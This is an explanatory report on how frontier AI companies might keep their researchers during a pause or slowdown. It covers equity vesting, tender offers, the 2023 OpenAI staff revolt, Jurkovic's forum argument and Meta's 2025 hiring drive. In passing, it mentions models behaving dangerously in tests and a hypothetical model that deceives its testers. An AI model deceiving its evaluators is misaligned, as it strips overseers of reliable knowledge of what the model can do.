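# Retaining AI researchers during a pause or slowdown in development

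## What a pause changes for the people who build AI models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A pause temporarily stops a defined part of that work, such as one kind of training, while other work continues. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace without stopping the work completely. A company may pause or slow down because a model has behaved dangerously in tests or because its safeguards are not ready. Both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training in 2026.

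A pause or slowdown creates a staffing problem. The people whose work stops still have skills that other companies want, and some of those companies have not stopped. How likely they are to leave depends on which jobs the pause affects, how the company pays its staff, and why they joined.

### The work, and which parts of it stop

Building a frontier model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, code and often images from an enormous body of data. Researchers choose the model's size and the mix of data, then monitor a run that can last months. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic process adjusts it based on its score. RL staff write the tasks and the scoring rules. Infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips working together throughout, and evaluation staff measure what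 the finished model can do, including anything dangerous.

Most of this work counts as capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more. Safety research aims to make them reliable, controllable and secure. The two overlap, since developers also use RL training to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

The table covers four kinds of pause. Its entries are inferences from the nature of the jobs, and a real pause may fit more than one row.

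| What the company pauses | Whose main work stops | Whose work goes on |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The team on that run | Everyone else; the chips can go to another run |
| One class of training, such as RL on long computer tasks | Researchers who design those tasks and their scoring | Pre-training, other RL training, evaluation, safety research |
| Deployment only | Launch and product staff | Nearly all researchers, who can still use the model internally |
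| All frontier work | Pre-training and RL researchers, and many infrastructure engineers | Safety research and evaluation on existing models, small experiments, service to customers |

Losing a single training run is nearly routine for these teams. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors runs may take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with no guarantee that any of them succeeds. A deployment pause barely changes a researcher's daily work, though it delays revenue and so may affect the value of their shares. Only a stop to all frontier work leaves a large part of the research staff without their main job, and even then the company can try redeployment, which means moving them to other work within the company. A pause broad enough to cover internal use also affects safety researchers who study the newest models, because they can no longer use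 those models.

The length of a pause matters as well as its breadth. A two-week halt with a restart date resembles a delay, but during an open-ended halt people have to guess when, or whether, their work will resume. Some companies have also promised a conditional pause, meaning they will stop if they see a stated danger sign or lack a stated safeguard. Staff who join after such a promise at least know that it exists.

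### Why these people are hard to replace

Very few people have run training at the largest scale. In the US in 2025, the biggest offers went only to the "tiny handful" who had built frontier-scale models, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025). A recruiter interviewed in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (roughly, "From interns on 5,000 yuan a day to nine-figure salaries, the fight for AI talent goes mad") estimated that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. Recruiters profit from scarcity, so the figure deserves some suspicion, but a personnel officer at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a 2024 target list with only a few hundred names.

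The skill is scarce because people learn it by directing very large training runs. Only a few companies own enough chips for such a run, and only a few people at those companies get to direct one.

Much of what AI researchers learn is never written down. Chinese researchers call it the "recipe": how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which order to train in, and the small tricks that make a run work. Part of the recipe is knowing what has failed. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, Wallstreetcn reported, so a mistake can cost far more than the salaries of the researchers who would have known to avoid it. Published papers supply little of this knowledge. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades through publication records and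 US Census employment data, and found that those who moved into industry published less and patented more.

### Pay, vesting and the price of progress

Salaries are high. Fortune (2026) reported base pay above $400,000 at Anthropic. The larger sums come as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 staff, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Companies also pay signing bonuses to new hires and retention bonuses to people who agree to stay for a set time.

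Employees who receive an equity grant come to own it gradually by staying at the company, on a schedule known as vesting. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* illustrates the common pattern with a grant of 20,000 shares that vests over four years. Nothing vests until the first anniversary, the "cliff", when 5,000 shares vest at once. By the end of the second year the employee owns 10,000. Anyone who leaves generally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

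To recruit staff, AI companies have weakened the vesting cliff, the period new employees must work before they receive their first shares. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the cliff altogether, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The stated purpose was to let new staff take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares arrived (Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025). A side effect for a company that pauses is that researchers who leave for a rival without a cliff start to own shares there almost at once.

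Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, so many AI companies let staff sell them through arranged sales called tender offers. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists three at OpenAI: $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in 2026, at company valuations that rose from $157 billion to $852 billion. Anthropic completed one of about $4.66 billion in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. An expected tender offer gives staff some reason to delay leaving. But former employees could also sell in both companies' most recent offers, so people whose shares have already vested don't need to stay for the next one.

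Unvested equity does keep people at a company. On September 30, 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. They stood to lose the remaining $46 billion or so if they left that day.

That sum moves with the share price. In the earlier example of a 20,000-share grant, an employee who leaves after two years gives up $830,000 if the shares are worth $83 each, the price at which Anthropic listed in November 2026. If a pause lowers the price by 30 percent, the employee gives up $581,000, and a rival can make up the loss with about $250,000 less. The effect is greater for newcomers with options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Anthropic's staff hold some early options with an average price of 52 cents, and those would still be worth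 more than $57 each after such a fall, but a recent hire's option to buy at $80 would have no immediate value.

Anthropic has given investors reason to think a pause would lower its share price, though the figures don't prove it. More than 80 percent of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company also acknowledged that its safety measures could slow it relative to rivals without similar constraints. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as a bet on AI systems that speed up AI research. If rivals paused at the same time, any one company's shares would presumably fall less.

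Equity also does less to retain people who already have enough of it. A marketplace for private shares estimated that 598 Anthropic employees, not counting the founders, would each hold at least $100 million after the listing. The estimate rests on a model, and Reuters could not verify it. Still, people with that much money have little reason to stay for unvested shares or to leave for a rival's money.

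### What researchers want besides money

According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from the summer of 2026, top researchers say that besides pay they care about computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to follow their preferred technical approach. Status, ambition and ideological differences matter too. People tend to state flattering motives, but these fit the way the companies work.

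A pause would most clearly change researchers' access to computing power, which they need to test ideas. At OpenAI, researchers already have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). A pause might free chips for people outside the halted work while taking them from those inside it. It also threatens the standing that comes from working at the frontier. *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction* (Woo) quotes someone asking, "Why would you go to a less advanced lab just for money?" During a long pause, the company may become the less advanced lab. Young Chinese researchers say that a part in the core training of a leading model this year is worth more to them than cash, because it decides which jobs they can get later.

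Some researchers told Axios that they believe they have a shrinking window to earn a premium for their expertise before AI systems automate more of their work. If a researcher expects that window to last three more years, a six-month pause would take up a sixth of it.

Researchers' influence over their company and belief in its mission can help it keep them during a pause. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion at their own companies, which suggests that many would rather change how their employer acts than leave. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports data from the investment firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the staff it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Anthropic's employees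 cited autonomy and open intellectual debate, and its commitment to safety had drawn some well-known engineers. The popularity of its models with programmers may also explain part of the gap. All of these figures predate the pauses of 2026.

For people who joined for the mission, a pause may be evidence that the company means what it says, and a lack of such evidence can push them to leave. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions (Scripps News, *AI safety shake-up*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that newer recruits come for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, a pause would help Anthropic keep its longer-serving staff but make its newer recruits more likely to leave.

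### Idle staff, lost staff and staff who join a rival

A company that pauses may fear that its people will sit idle. It still has to pay them, while their morale drops and their skills go stale in a fast-moving field. But the company keeps the knowledge of how to build its models, and work can restart within days. Some companies deliberately pay for more staff than they need. ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other away, an employee told Chinese reporters.

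A company may also fear that people will leave frontier work for a university, a government post or a long rest. It would then lose their knowledge and restart more slowly, but no competitor would gain. High industry pay limits how many people leave this way. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, according to Education Research Report. Founding a start-up falls between leaving the field and joining a rival. One Chinese investor remarked that share options never keep a determined founder from leaving, but that such a person is at least not helping a competitor. If the start-up trains frontier models, however, it becomes a competitor itself.

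The worst case for the company is that people take what they know to a rival that has not paused. Anthropic lists a failure to retain key staff among the risks to its investors, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* noted. Wallstreetcn gives an example of how much one hire can help a rival. Zhou Chang, who had led pre-training on mixed text and images at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024 and quickly helped it make the advances behind its video model, Seedance.

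A pause delays a dangerous capability only if other companies do not reach it just as soon. Researchers who leave for a rival can help it get there earlier, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Their departure also shrinks the pausing company's lead, which is the time it can use to be careful, and leaves fewer people to fix whatever prompted the pause. An executive who foresees this has a reason never to pause. Knowledge can leak even when nobody resigns, because some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, and a pause gives people time to interview.

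The danger is limited because a researcher who leaves lawfully for a rival takes only what they remember, not model files, code or chips. A rival at the same level may learn little from the researcher, though one a year behind may learn a great deal. A researcher who cares about safety may also make the new employer more careful.

People in the AI industry change jobs often even without a pause. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week of June 2026. ByteDance's model team lost nearly 70 key technical staff in a single year. According to SignalFire, between 20 and 36 percent of recent hires at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had left before any of the 2026 pauses began.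 A resignation in the weeks after a pause is therefore weak evidence that the pause caused it, unless departures rise above the usual rate or the people who leave give the pause as their reason.

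## The argument that staff departures make a pause costly, and the remedies proposed

In late 2023, Nikola Jurkovic, posting on the forum LessWrong as nikola, argued in *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* (Jurkovic, 2023) that fear of losing staff might stop an executive from ever pausing. AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Jurkovic wrote that he knew "approximately nothing" about how these companies govern themselves and assumed that they had basically no plans for a conditional pause. A commenter who identified as an Anthropic employee replied that the company had promised in writing to plan for one. The post offers no data, so its conclusion depends on whether each step of the reasoning holds.

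### How fear of departures could prevent a pause

The argument starts with the people who train frontier models, because a conditional pause would stop their work first. Jurkovic expected some of them to move to other roles, some to have little left to do, and some perhaps to lose their jobs. He thought these researchers had the highest status in the company, above safety and product staff, and were among its longest-serving employees, since companies had hired most of their product staff recently. Researchers with that standing can turn their colleagues against a decision. If they leave instead, they take insider knowledge and rare skills to a rival that has not paused.

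An executive who expects to lose the best capabilities researchers has a strong reason not to pause. Companies that do pause will keep losing people to companies that don't, even if no executive foresaw it. After several pauses, the most skilled researchers would be concentrated at the companies least willing to stop.

Jurkovic also argued that staff departures can harm everyone else, as well as the company that loses the staff. Any company that reaches the point where it should pause may miss or ignore the danger sign, so it is safer if few companies reach that point. A researcher who changes employer may help one more company reach it. This harm is greatest when the new employer is well behind, and it doesn't depend on how much the old employer loses.

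Staff can also defeat a pause without resigning. Jurkovic mentioned people who break the commitment from inside, and a commenter on a later forum post, *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, wanted assurance that capabilities staff would not continue research that stops short of training a frontier model. Small experiments can produce methods that a company uses once it restarts, so even if it kept all its unhappy staff, the pause could delay progress very little.

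Most of these steps are plausible, but none of them shows how many people would leave. A long pause might make a company fall behind, and there is some evidence that researchers leave companies that do. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, reported that DeepMind's models no longer held the top places in public rankings and that it released models more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had just hired Jumper and Shazeer. The causation may run the other way, though, since losing senior researchers can also slow a company down. DeepMind also had not paused, so its staff were not reacting to an announced stop or weighing a safety reason for it against their own prospects.

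### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

Jurkovic cited a then-recent revolt at OpenAI as evidence that staff can force their employer to change course. On Friday, 17 November 2023, the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the three directors holding out resign and reinstate Altman. Jurkovic wrote that an overnight pause might provoke a backlash of similar size.

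The threat was credible because the staff had somewhere to go. In their letter, quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft*, they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at a new subsidiary. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the preparations in May 2026 while testifying at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft had finished the subsidiary's legal work within 24 hours of the dismissal and had estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff could cost nearly $25 billion. If that sum covered all 770 of them, it came to about $32 million each.

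Nadella made the offer because OpenAI's employees were planning to leave together, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was in the last stages of a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at about $86 billion. By the Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that they now expected no sale, or a lower price. In place of equity, OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which entitled them to part of its future profits. SemiAnalysis, in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, valued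 these units at more than $10 million for each key employee and guessed that Microsoft would replace them with its own shares, vesting over several years. Signatories could therefore hope to be paid even if the board did not give way.

OpenAI reinstated Altman late that Tuesday night. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark, reported that the sale was again set to go ahead at the same valuation, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more.

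Nearly all of a frontier company's staff organised within a weekend in 2023, and their threat to leave helped overturn a board decision. It is much less clear that a pause would cause anything similar. The staff in 2023 were supporting their chief executive, who was ready to lead them at the new employer, but the chief executive would normally order the pause. Everyone from researchers to office staff also shared a simple demand, whereas in a pause much of the company could continue its work and some staff would be in favour.

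The reasons for a pause would probably also be clearer to staff than the reasons for Altman's dismissal. Even Nadella could not get clear answers from the directors about why they had dismissed him. A company that pauses after a dangerous test result can show its staff the result, and if it had promised in advance to stop at that point, the decision need not surprise them.

Outside support was unusually strong as well. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that OpenAI's investors were pressing for Altman's return and that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose it. Investors might well side with staff against a pause too, so the two situations differ only partly in this respect. But few companies would offer jobs to 770 people at once. Microsoft already depended on OpenAI's technology and was protecting its investment,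 while an ordinary rival would probably recruit only the few dozen researchers it most wanted. Losing them might still damage the company, but each researcher would be deciding on a separate offer.

The board gave way before the threat was tested, so nobody learned how many of the 747 would have left. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and refusing may have been awkward. The letter shows how many people were willing to make a threat together, but a company planning a pause also needs to know how many would resign individually.

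### What one researcher would weigh up

In a simple calculation, a researcher's decision to leave depends on her current pay, a rival's offer and the cost of moving. As an illustration, suppose she receives $0.5 million in cash and $1.5 million in equity a year, and a rival offers her a package worth $2.2 million. Moving would cost her $0.4 million, counting the disruption of changing jobs and the shares she would forfeit shortly before they vested. Over the first year, leaving is then worth $1.8 million and staying is worth $2.0 million, so she stays.

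Now her company pauses, and the expected value of her equity drops by 30 percent, to $1.05 million. That reduces the value of staying to $1.55 million, so she leaves unless the company pays her another $250,000 a year. Doing the same for 500 people in her position would cost $125 million a year.

In general, she stays as long as

C + (1 − d)E + M ≥ R − K

where C is her cash pay, E is her equity before the pause, d is the fraction of its value that she expects the pause to destroy, M is the money value she puts on the mission, R is the rival's offer and K is the cost of moving. The table changes one of these at a time. Its last row assumes that the rival's package contains $0.5 million in cash and $1.7 million in equity.

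| Illustrative case | Staying is worth | Leaving is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $2.00M | $1.80M | She stays |
| Pause, equity loses 30% | $1.55M | $1.80M | She leaves |
| Same pause, but $1.0M of her equity had been cash | $1.85M | $1.80M | She stays |
| Same pause and original pay, but she values the mission at $0.3M a year | $1.85M | $1.80M | She stays |
| Same pause and original pay, but the rival pauses too and its equity also loses 30% | $1.55M | $1.29M | She stays |

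With her original pay, and if she places no value on the mission, a fall of just over 13 percent in her equity makes leaving the better choice. With $1.0 million moved into cash, the shares would have to fall by more than 40 percent. Nobody knows how much a real pause would move the share price. In the discussion under *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, one participant expected the price to fall if a company announced that further scaling was irresponsible, especially if its competitors carried on. Another pointed out that the company could keep selling its existing models and developing narrow systems, such as ones for protein folding or self-driving cars.

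The value of the mission is even harder to estimate. A pause may raise it for a researcher who joined to make AI safe, while a colleague who joined to build the most capable model loses that part of the job along with part of his equity. The company cannot observe either person's M. Paying all 500 the extra $0.25 million wastes money on people who would have stayed anyway, while paying only those who threaten to leave gives everyone a reason to make the same threat.

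The length of the pause matters because moving costs the researcher $0.4 million once, while her loss from the pause grows each week. In an ordinary year the rival pays $0.2 million more than she earns now, which doesn't cover the cost of moving. Suppose the equity she earns during a pause is worth 30 percent less, and the shares recover when work restarts. She then loses about $17,000 in a two-week pause, which is too little to justify moving, and $450,000 in a year-long pause, which is enough. On these figures, the pause has to last a little more than five months before moving pays for itself within the year.

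That threshold depends on how long she expects to stay with the rival. If she expects to stay two years, the one-off cost of moving is half as large per year, and she would be indifferent between the two jobs even without a pause. She also loses little by waiting a few weeks when nobody knows how long a pause will last, so few departures in the first month would be weak evidence about how many people will leave in the sixth.

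Departures from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, suggest that the timing of equity matters. The company lost 13 of its 42 original team members, including three of its six co-founders, in little more than a year. Several left around the usual twelve-month vesting cliff, according to Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish article that relies on Business Insider's reporting. Vesting was only part of the cause, since the company had not paused and rivals offered some staff several billion kronor (hundreds of millions of dollars) over several years. But a pause that begins just after many employees have vested looks riskier than one that begins just before. The start-up still grew from about 40 people to more than 150 over the same period, while a company that had stopped its main work would struggle to recruit like that.

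### Cash, share buybacks and paid leave

Jurkovic's list of remedies said little about how companies pay their staff. A commenter added a remedy that they called an "extremely major" omission: companies should pay people mainly in money that keeps its value if capabilities work stops. This would make staff less likely to resign, and it would also give them less reason to revolt because they would lose less from a pause.

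Paying more in cash also has drawbacks. Moving $1.0 million of pay from equity to cash for each of 500 researchers takes an extra $500 million in cash every year, whether or not a pause happens. The company gives away less equity in return, but a pause may delay the revenue it would use to pay them. Cash that has already been paid also gives a researcher no reason to stay. If the switch left the researcher with fewer unvested shares to forfeit and cut her moving costs from $0.4 million to $0.3 million, leaving would be worth $1.9 million and staying $1.85 million, so she would leave after all.

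A promise to top up pay only during a pause would be cheaper, at $125 million a year in the example. But staff would have to believe that a company with falling revenue would honour it.

For equity that employees already own, another commenter suggested that companies buy it back. Employees who have sold their shares no longer lose money on them when the price falls, so they have one less reason to oppose a pause. But a sale due to close in a few weeks gives everyone who hopes to sell a reason to fight any decision that might prevent it, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. A company that buys shares shortly before a pause it privately expects also pays staff more than it believes the shares are worth, and its other investors would have grounds to object. The sale may also make some employees rich enough to leave for good.

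Jurkovic proposed paid leave for unhappy employees, and in his summary he was willing to extend it to several years. People on leave with full pay have less reason to accept another job, and the company can still call them back. If the 500 researchers in the example all took a year's leave and received their cash pay plus the $0.25 million top-up, the company would spend $375 million in cash on people who did no work, and their equity would keep vesting. A sceptical commenter thought no company would do this for long, because it would be giving up its lead and spending its reserves on idle staff in an industry where each advance costs more than the one before.

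Paid leave also replaces researchers' income but not the standing they gain from recent frontier work. It seems better suited to people who are tired or disagree with the pause than to a whole research department.

### Early notice, restructuring plans and a second job for everyone

Much of the damage Jurkovic feared would come from a pause taking staff by surprise. He suggested that companies warn their staff when a pause looks likely within the next year, and said they might estimate the chance by running internal prediction markets. In such a market, employees trade contracts that pay out if a pause happens, so the price reflects their combined estimate of how likely it is. Employees who see the chance rising can choose other projects, put off buying a house, or help plan the restructuring.

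The same warning can bring departures forward. Suppose the researcher in the example learns of a 50 percent chance of a pause that would cut the value of her equity by 30 percent. The equity's expected value drops by 15 percent, which lowers the value of staying to $1.775 million, so she leaves for the rival's $1.8 million before any pause begins. A forecast could also leak to investors, and the executives who decide on pauses could move the share price by hinting at their plans. Some dangers will not be apparent a year in advance.

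It may be safer to warn employees when they join. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes that the company tell each new employee that it plans by default to pause at some point, and that their equity "might tank" when it does. People who can't accept that will work elsewhere, and those who join will have allowed for the risk when agreeing on their pay. But the company then has a smaller pool to recruit from, and employees may give little thought to a first-day warning four years later if their shares are worth ten times as much.

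By 2026 Jurkovic was urging companies to practise pausing, as well as warning them. He described pausing as a hazy set of actions, most of which become easier once there is a precedent, and he wanted companies to try small versions before they needed large ones. A short pause that ends on time gives staff evidence about what the next short pause will be like, but less evidence about a long one. A company that had only paused for a fortnight might find its staff badly prepared for a year-long pause.

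His 2023 list also included keeping an up-to-date restructuring plan, so that fewer people would be left without a role. A further suggestion, from the discussion below the post, was to give every employee a "pause role", meaning a research project or team to join if work stopped. For instance, a researcher who designs RL tasks might already know that she would spend a pause building tests for deceptive behaviour, and might already have met the team she would join.

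Participants disagreed about how hard such a switch would be. One saw few examples of large parts of a big company changing their work within days or weeks. Companies did so at the start of the Covid pandemic, but they had little choice. This participant thought a company unsure whether to pause would find its staff harder to move. Another replied that software companies reorganise large groups all the time. In this participant's view, the people who keep servers running or clean data mostly don't care what the servers and data are for, so only fairly few researchers would need new projects, and the good researchers probably had safety ideas already.

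That reply is convincing about support staff, but Jurkovic was worried about the researchers. A plan for them may also go out of date, because the useful work depends on the cause of the pause. If someone has stolen a model, the company needs security engineers, and if a model has deceived its testers, the company needs people who can find out why. One commenter therefore thought the outcome would depend on the size of the company's existing safety effort. A company that already devotes dozens of percent of its people and resources to safety could gradually absorb the rest into that work, while one with a tiny safety team could not and probably wouldn't pause in the first place.

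Reassigned staff may not do the new work well, either. In the later discussion, one participant argued that a frontier company is a poor place for safety research during a pause. Its staff would be used to scaling up, strongly attached to building powerful systems, and in reach of deals that would make them rich if they pushed ahead. He thought many of them should leave for organisations better suited to the problem. Others answered that the same people would have talent, expertise and a few months' lead in working with the most capable models, and that many had joined because of the dangers. If the critic is right, the aim should be to keep researchers away from rivals' capabilities teams, and keeping them at their old employer matters much less.

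### Culture, and agreements with rivals

Jurkovic hoped that companies could build a culture in which staff see small personal sacrifices during a restructuring as virtuous. This would raise M in the calculation at almost no cost. It would also help with staff who stay but keep working on capabilities, which bonuses can't reliably prevent. But the researcher in the example gives up $450,000 a year in expected pay, which is not a small sacrifice for most people. Culture also spreads slowly through a company that hires fast. A strong sense of mission can even work against a pause, because staff who believe their company is the most careful one may conclude that stopping would give the lead to a less careful competitor.

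The last proposal on his list is for companies to commit to pausing together, which makes a rival's offer less attractive instead of raising the employee's pay. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), for example, proposes that when one developer finds dangerous capabilities in a model, the others also pause. The last row of the table shows that the researcher then stays without a bonus, although she is no better off than before. It is difficult to get every company that might hire her to join and keep its word.

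A pause imposed by law would apply to every company in a jurisdiction, so companies might leave. Jurkovic considered this possibility for a state pause in California, and expected that companies moving their headquarters and staff elsewhere would lose months of progress and a great many employees. People's attachment to where they live makes it harder for a company to relocate its staff, so in this case it would help a pause hold.

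### Whether keeping these people would slow anyone down

The sceptic who doubted that companies would pay for idleness also doubted that the payments would work for long. He argued that the talent is scarce only because fewer than a few thousand people had had access to large clusters of chips in the roughly five years since the transformer (the design behind today's language models) appeared. In his view, paying these people to stay away from capabilities work would keep their skills off the market only until tens of thousands of newcomers learned them, which high salaries encourage them to do.

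He is probably right over a long enough period, though newcomers can learn only as fast as companies give them places on large training runs. If training a replacement takes two years, keeping experienced staff through a six-month pause could deny a rival their help for the entire pause. Keeping them through a five-year pause would achieve much less. Retention is therefore most useful when a pause is long enough that people would otherwise leave but too short for rivals to train replacements.

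The same commenter expected governments to find willing staff whatever the companies did. He noted that tens of thousands of people worked eagerly on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, although they knew the danger to their own countries. Another participant predicted that governments would nationalise the companies and forbid researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else. This would retain the researchers, but he doubted that such a government would agree to pause at all.

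His other objection was that AI systems will increasingly do AI research themselves. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, would let a company replace scarce researchers with computing power, so a rival with few good researchers could still catch up. Jurkovic came to take this possibility very seriously, and in 2026 he thought the companies would more likely than not race ahead and start such a process within three years.

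If AI research becomes more automated, keeping researchers will do less to slow a rival down, and a company that pauses will lose less when they leave because its progress will depend more on chips and models. This would weaken both Jurkovic's argument and his remedies. Executives would find it harder to cite departing staff as the reason not to pause, but they would still fear losing the lead. That fear might grow, since a rival that carried on would have machines improving its models throughout the pause.

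## Paying staff to refuse rival offers: OpenAI and Meta, 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to build a leading AI research group within a few weeks by hiring researchers from other companies. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs to catch up with OpenAI and Google after a lukewarm response to Meta's Llama 4 model. He kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted, according to Fortune (2025), and many of them worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had not paused its research, so the contest shows how staff respond to a sharp rise in outside offers while their own work continues. A company that had paused would face the same offers but could give its staff fewer reasons to stay.

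### What Meta offered, and who accepted

Meta's largest packages reportedly came to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, which summarises reporting by Wired, adds that the first year's stock vested immediately and that Meta made at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff. Meta also offered large cash bonuses and compensation for equity that recruits would forfeit by leaving, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. That compensation makes unvested shares less effective at keeping staff, who then lose little by moving beyond the trouble of changing jobs.

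Meta disputes some of these figures. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the reports of $300 million packages false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Meta also disputed a report that it had offered Andrew Tulloch, a researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, $1.5 billion over at least six years. Wccftech's *Mark Zuckerberg's $1 Billion Offer To Poach Talent* puts offers to that start-up's staff at $200 million to $1 billion. Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI's people signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and sources inside OpenAI confirmed this for some cases, according to Techzine's *OpenAI eases pressure on staff as Meta headhunts key personnel*. Altman had an interest in making it look as though the recruits were leaving for money. However, several independent sources described offers of $100 million or more, so the remaining doubt is about the exact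 sums and conditions.

Few people left OpenAI for Meta in the first wave. Ngo (2025) reported in *'I'll fight to keep every one of you'* that the early recruits included Trapit Bansal and three members of the team that launched OpenAI's Zurich office. Another four senior researchers followed within a week, and Futurism counted at least eight departures. OpenAI then employed about 3,000 people, so eight was less than 0.3 percent of its staff, but a far larger share of the people who could lead frontier research.

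Axios reported that several of Meta's recruits "quickly" left, some of them for OpenAI, but gave no number. The immediate vesting may have made leaving easier, since someone who already owns the first year's stock keeps it after leaving.

Other researchers turned Meta down, including a senior OpenAI researcher who declined an offer to become its chief scientist. Ajay Agrawal, a University of Toronto economist who had talked to researchers involved in the contest, gave MacLellan (2025) two reasons for such refusals in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?*. Many thought their equity in a younger company might eventually be worth more than the offer, and some believed their work could shape the future of civilisation. Tulloch also refused in the summer, but the Wall Street Journal reported in October that he had left for Meta.

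The bidding soon fell from its peak, and by the end of August Meta had announced a hiring freeze in its AI division. A company that paused development in July would probably have lost more people than one that paused in September, even if both had treated their staff the same way.

### The week OpenAI closed

Around the start of July 2025, while Meta was still trying to recruit its staff, OpenAI largely shut down for a week, though executives kept working. Some staff had been working 80 hours a week, and the company wanted them to rest. Verdict reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, warned in a message dated June 28 that Meta might use the break to press people into quick decisions. Other research leaders also sent messages encouraging staff to stay.

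Chen's worry makes sense, because a recruiter can set a short deadline, and an employee at home has time to take the call but no colleagues nearby to discuss the offer with. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Shuts Down for a Week* speculated that the closure might instead make it harder for recruiters to recruit exhausted people one at a time.

It is unclear from the known departures which of them was right. Meta had hired at least four of the eight before Chen wrote his message, and a colleague's public complaint on June 29 shows that the other four had also left before the break was under way. No published count shows how many people decided to leave during the week off. OpenAI reopened and released its next major model, GPT-5, in August, so the closure did not cause anything like the mass exit that staff had threatened in 2023.

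The week off is weak evidence about pauses because it lacked most of what would make a pause hard to accept. Everyone knew the return date, no project had ended, and the company's valuation was rising. It does suggest that a company can stop work briefly, with a fixed end date, without losing most of its staff, even while a very rich rival is recruiting them. A company could also use OpenAI's precautions during a longer pause. Chen and other leaders offered to talk to anyone with doubts. A company that pauses could likewise keep its managers at work and ask staff to bring them any offer with a deadline before answering it.

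### Counteroffers and instalment bonuses

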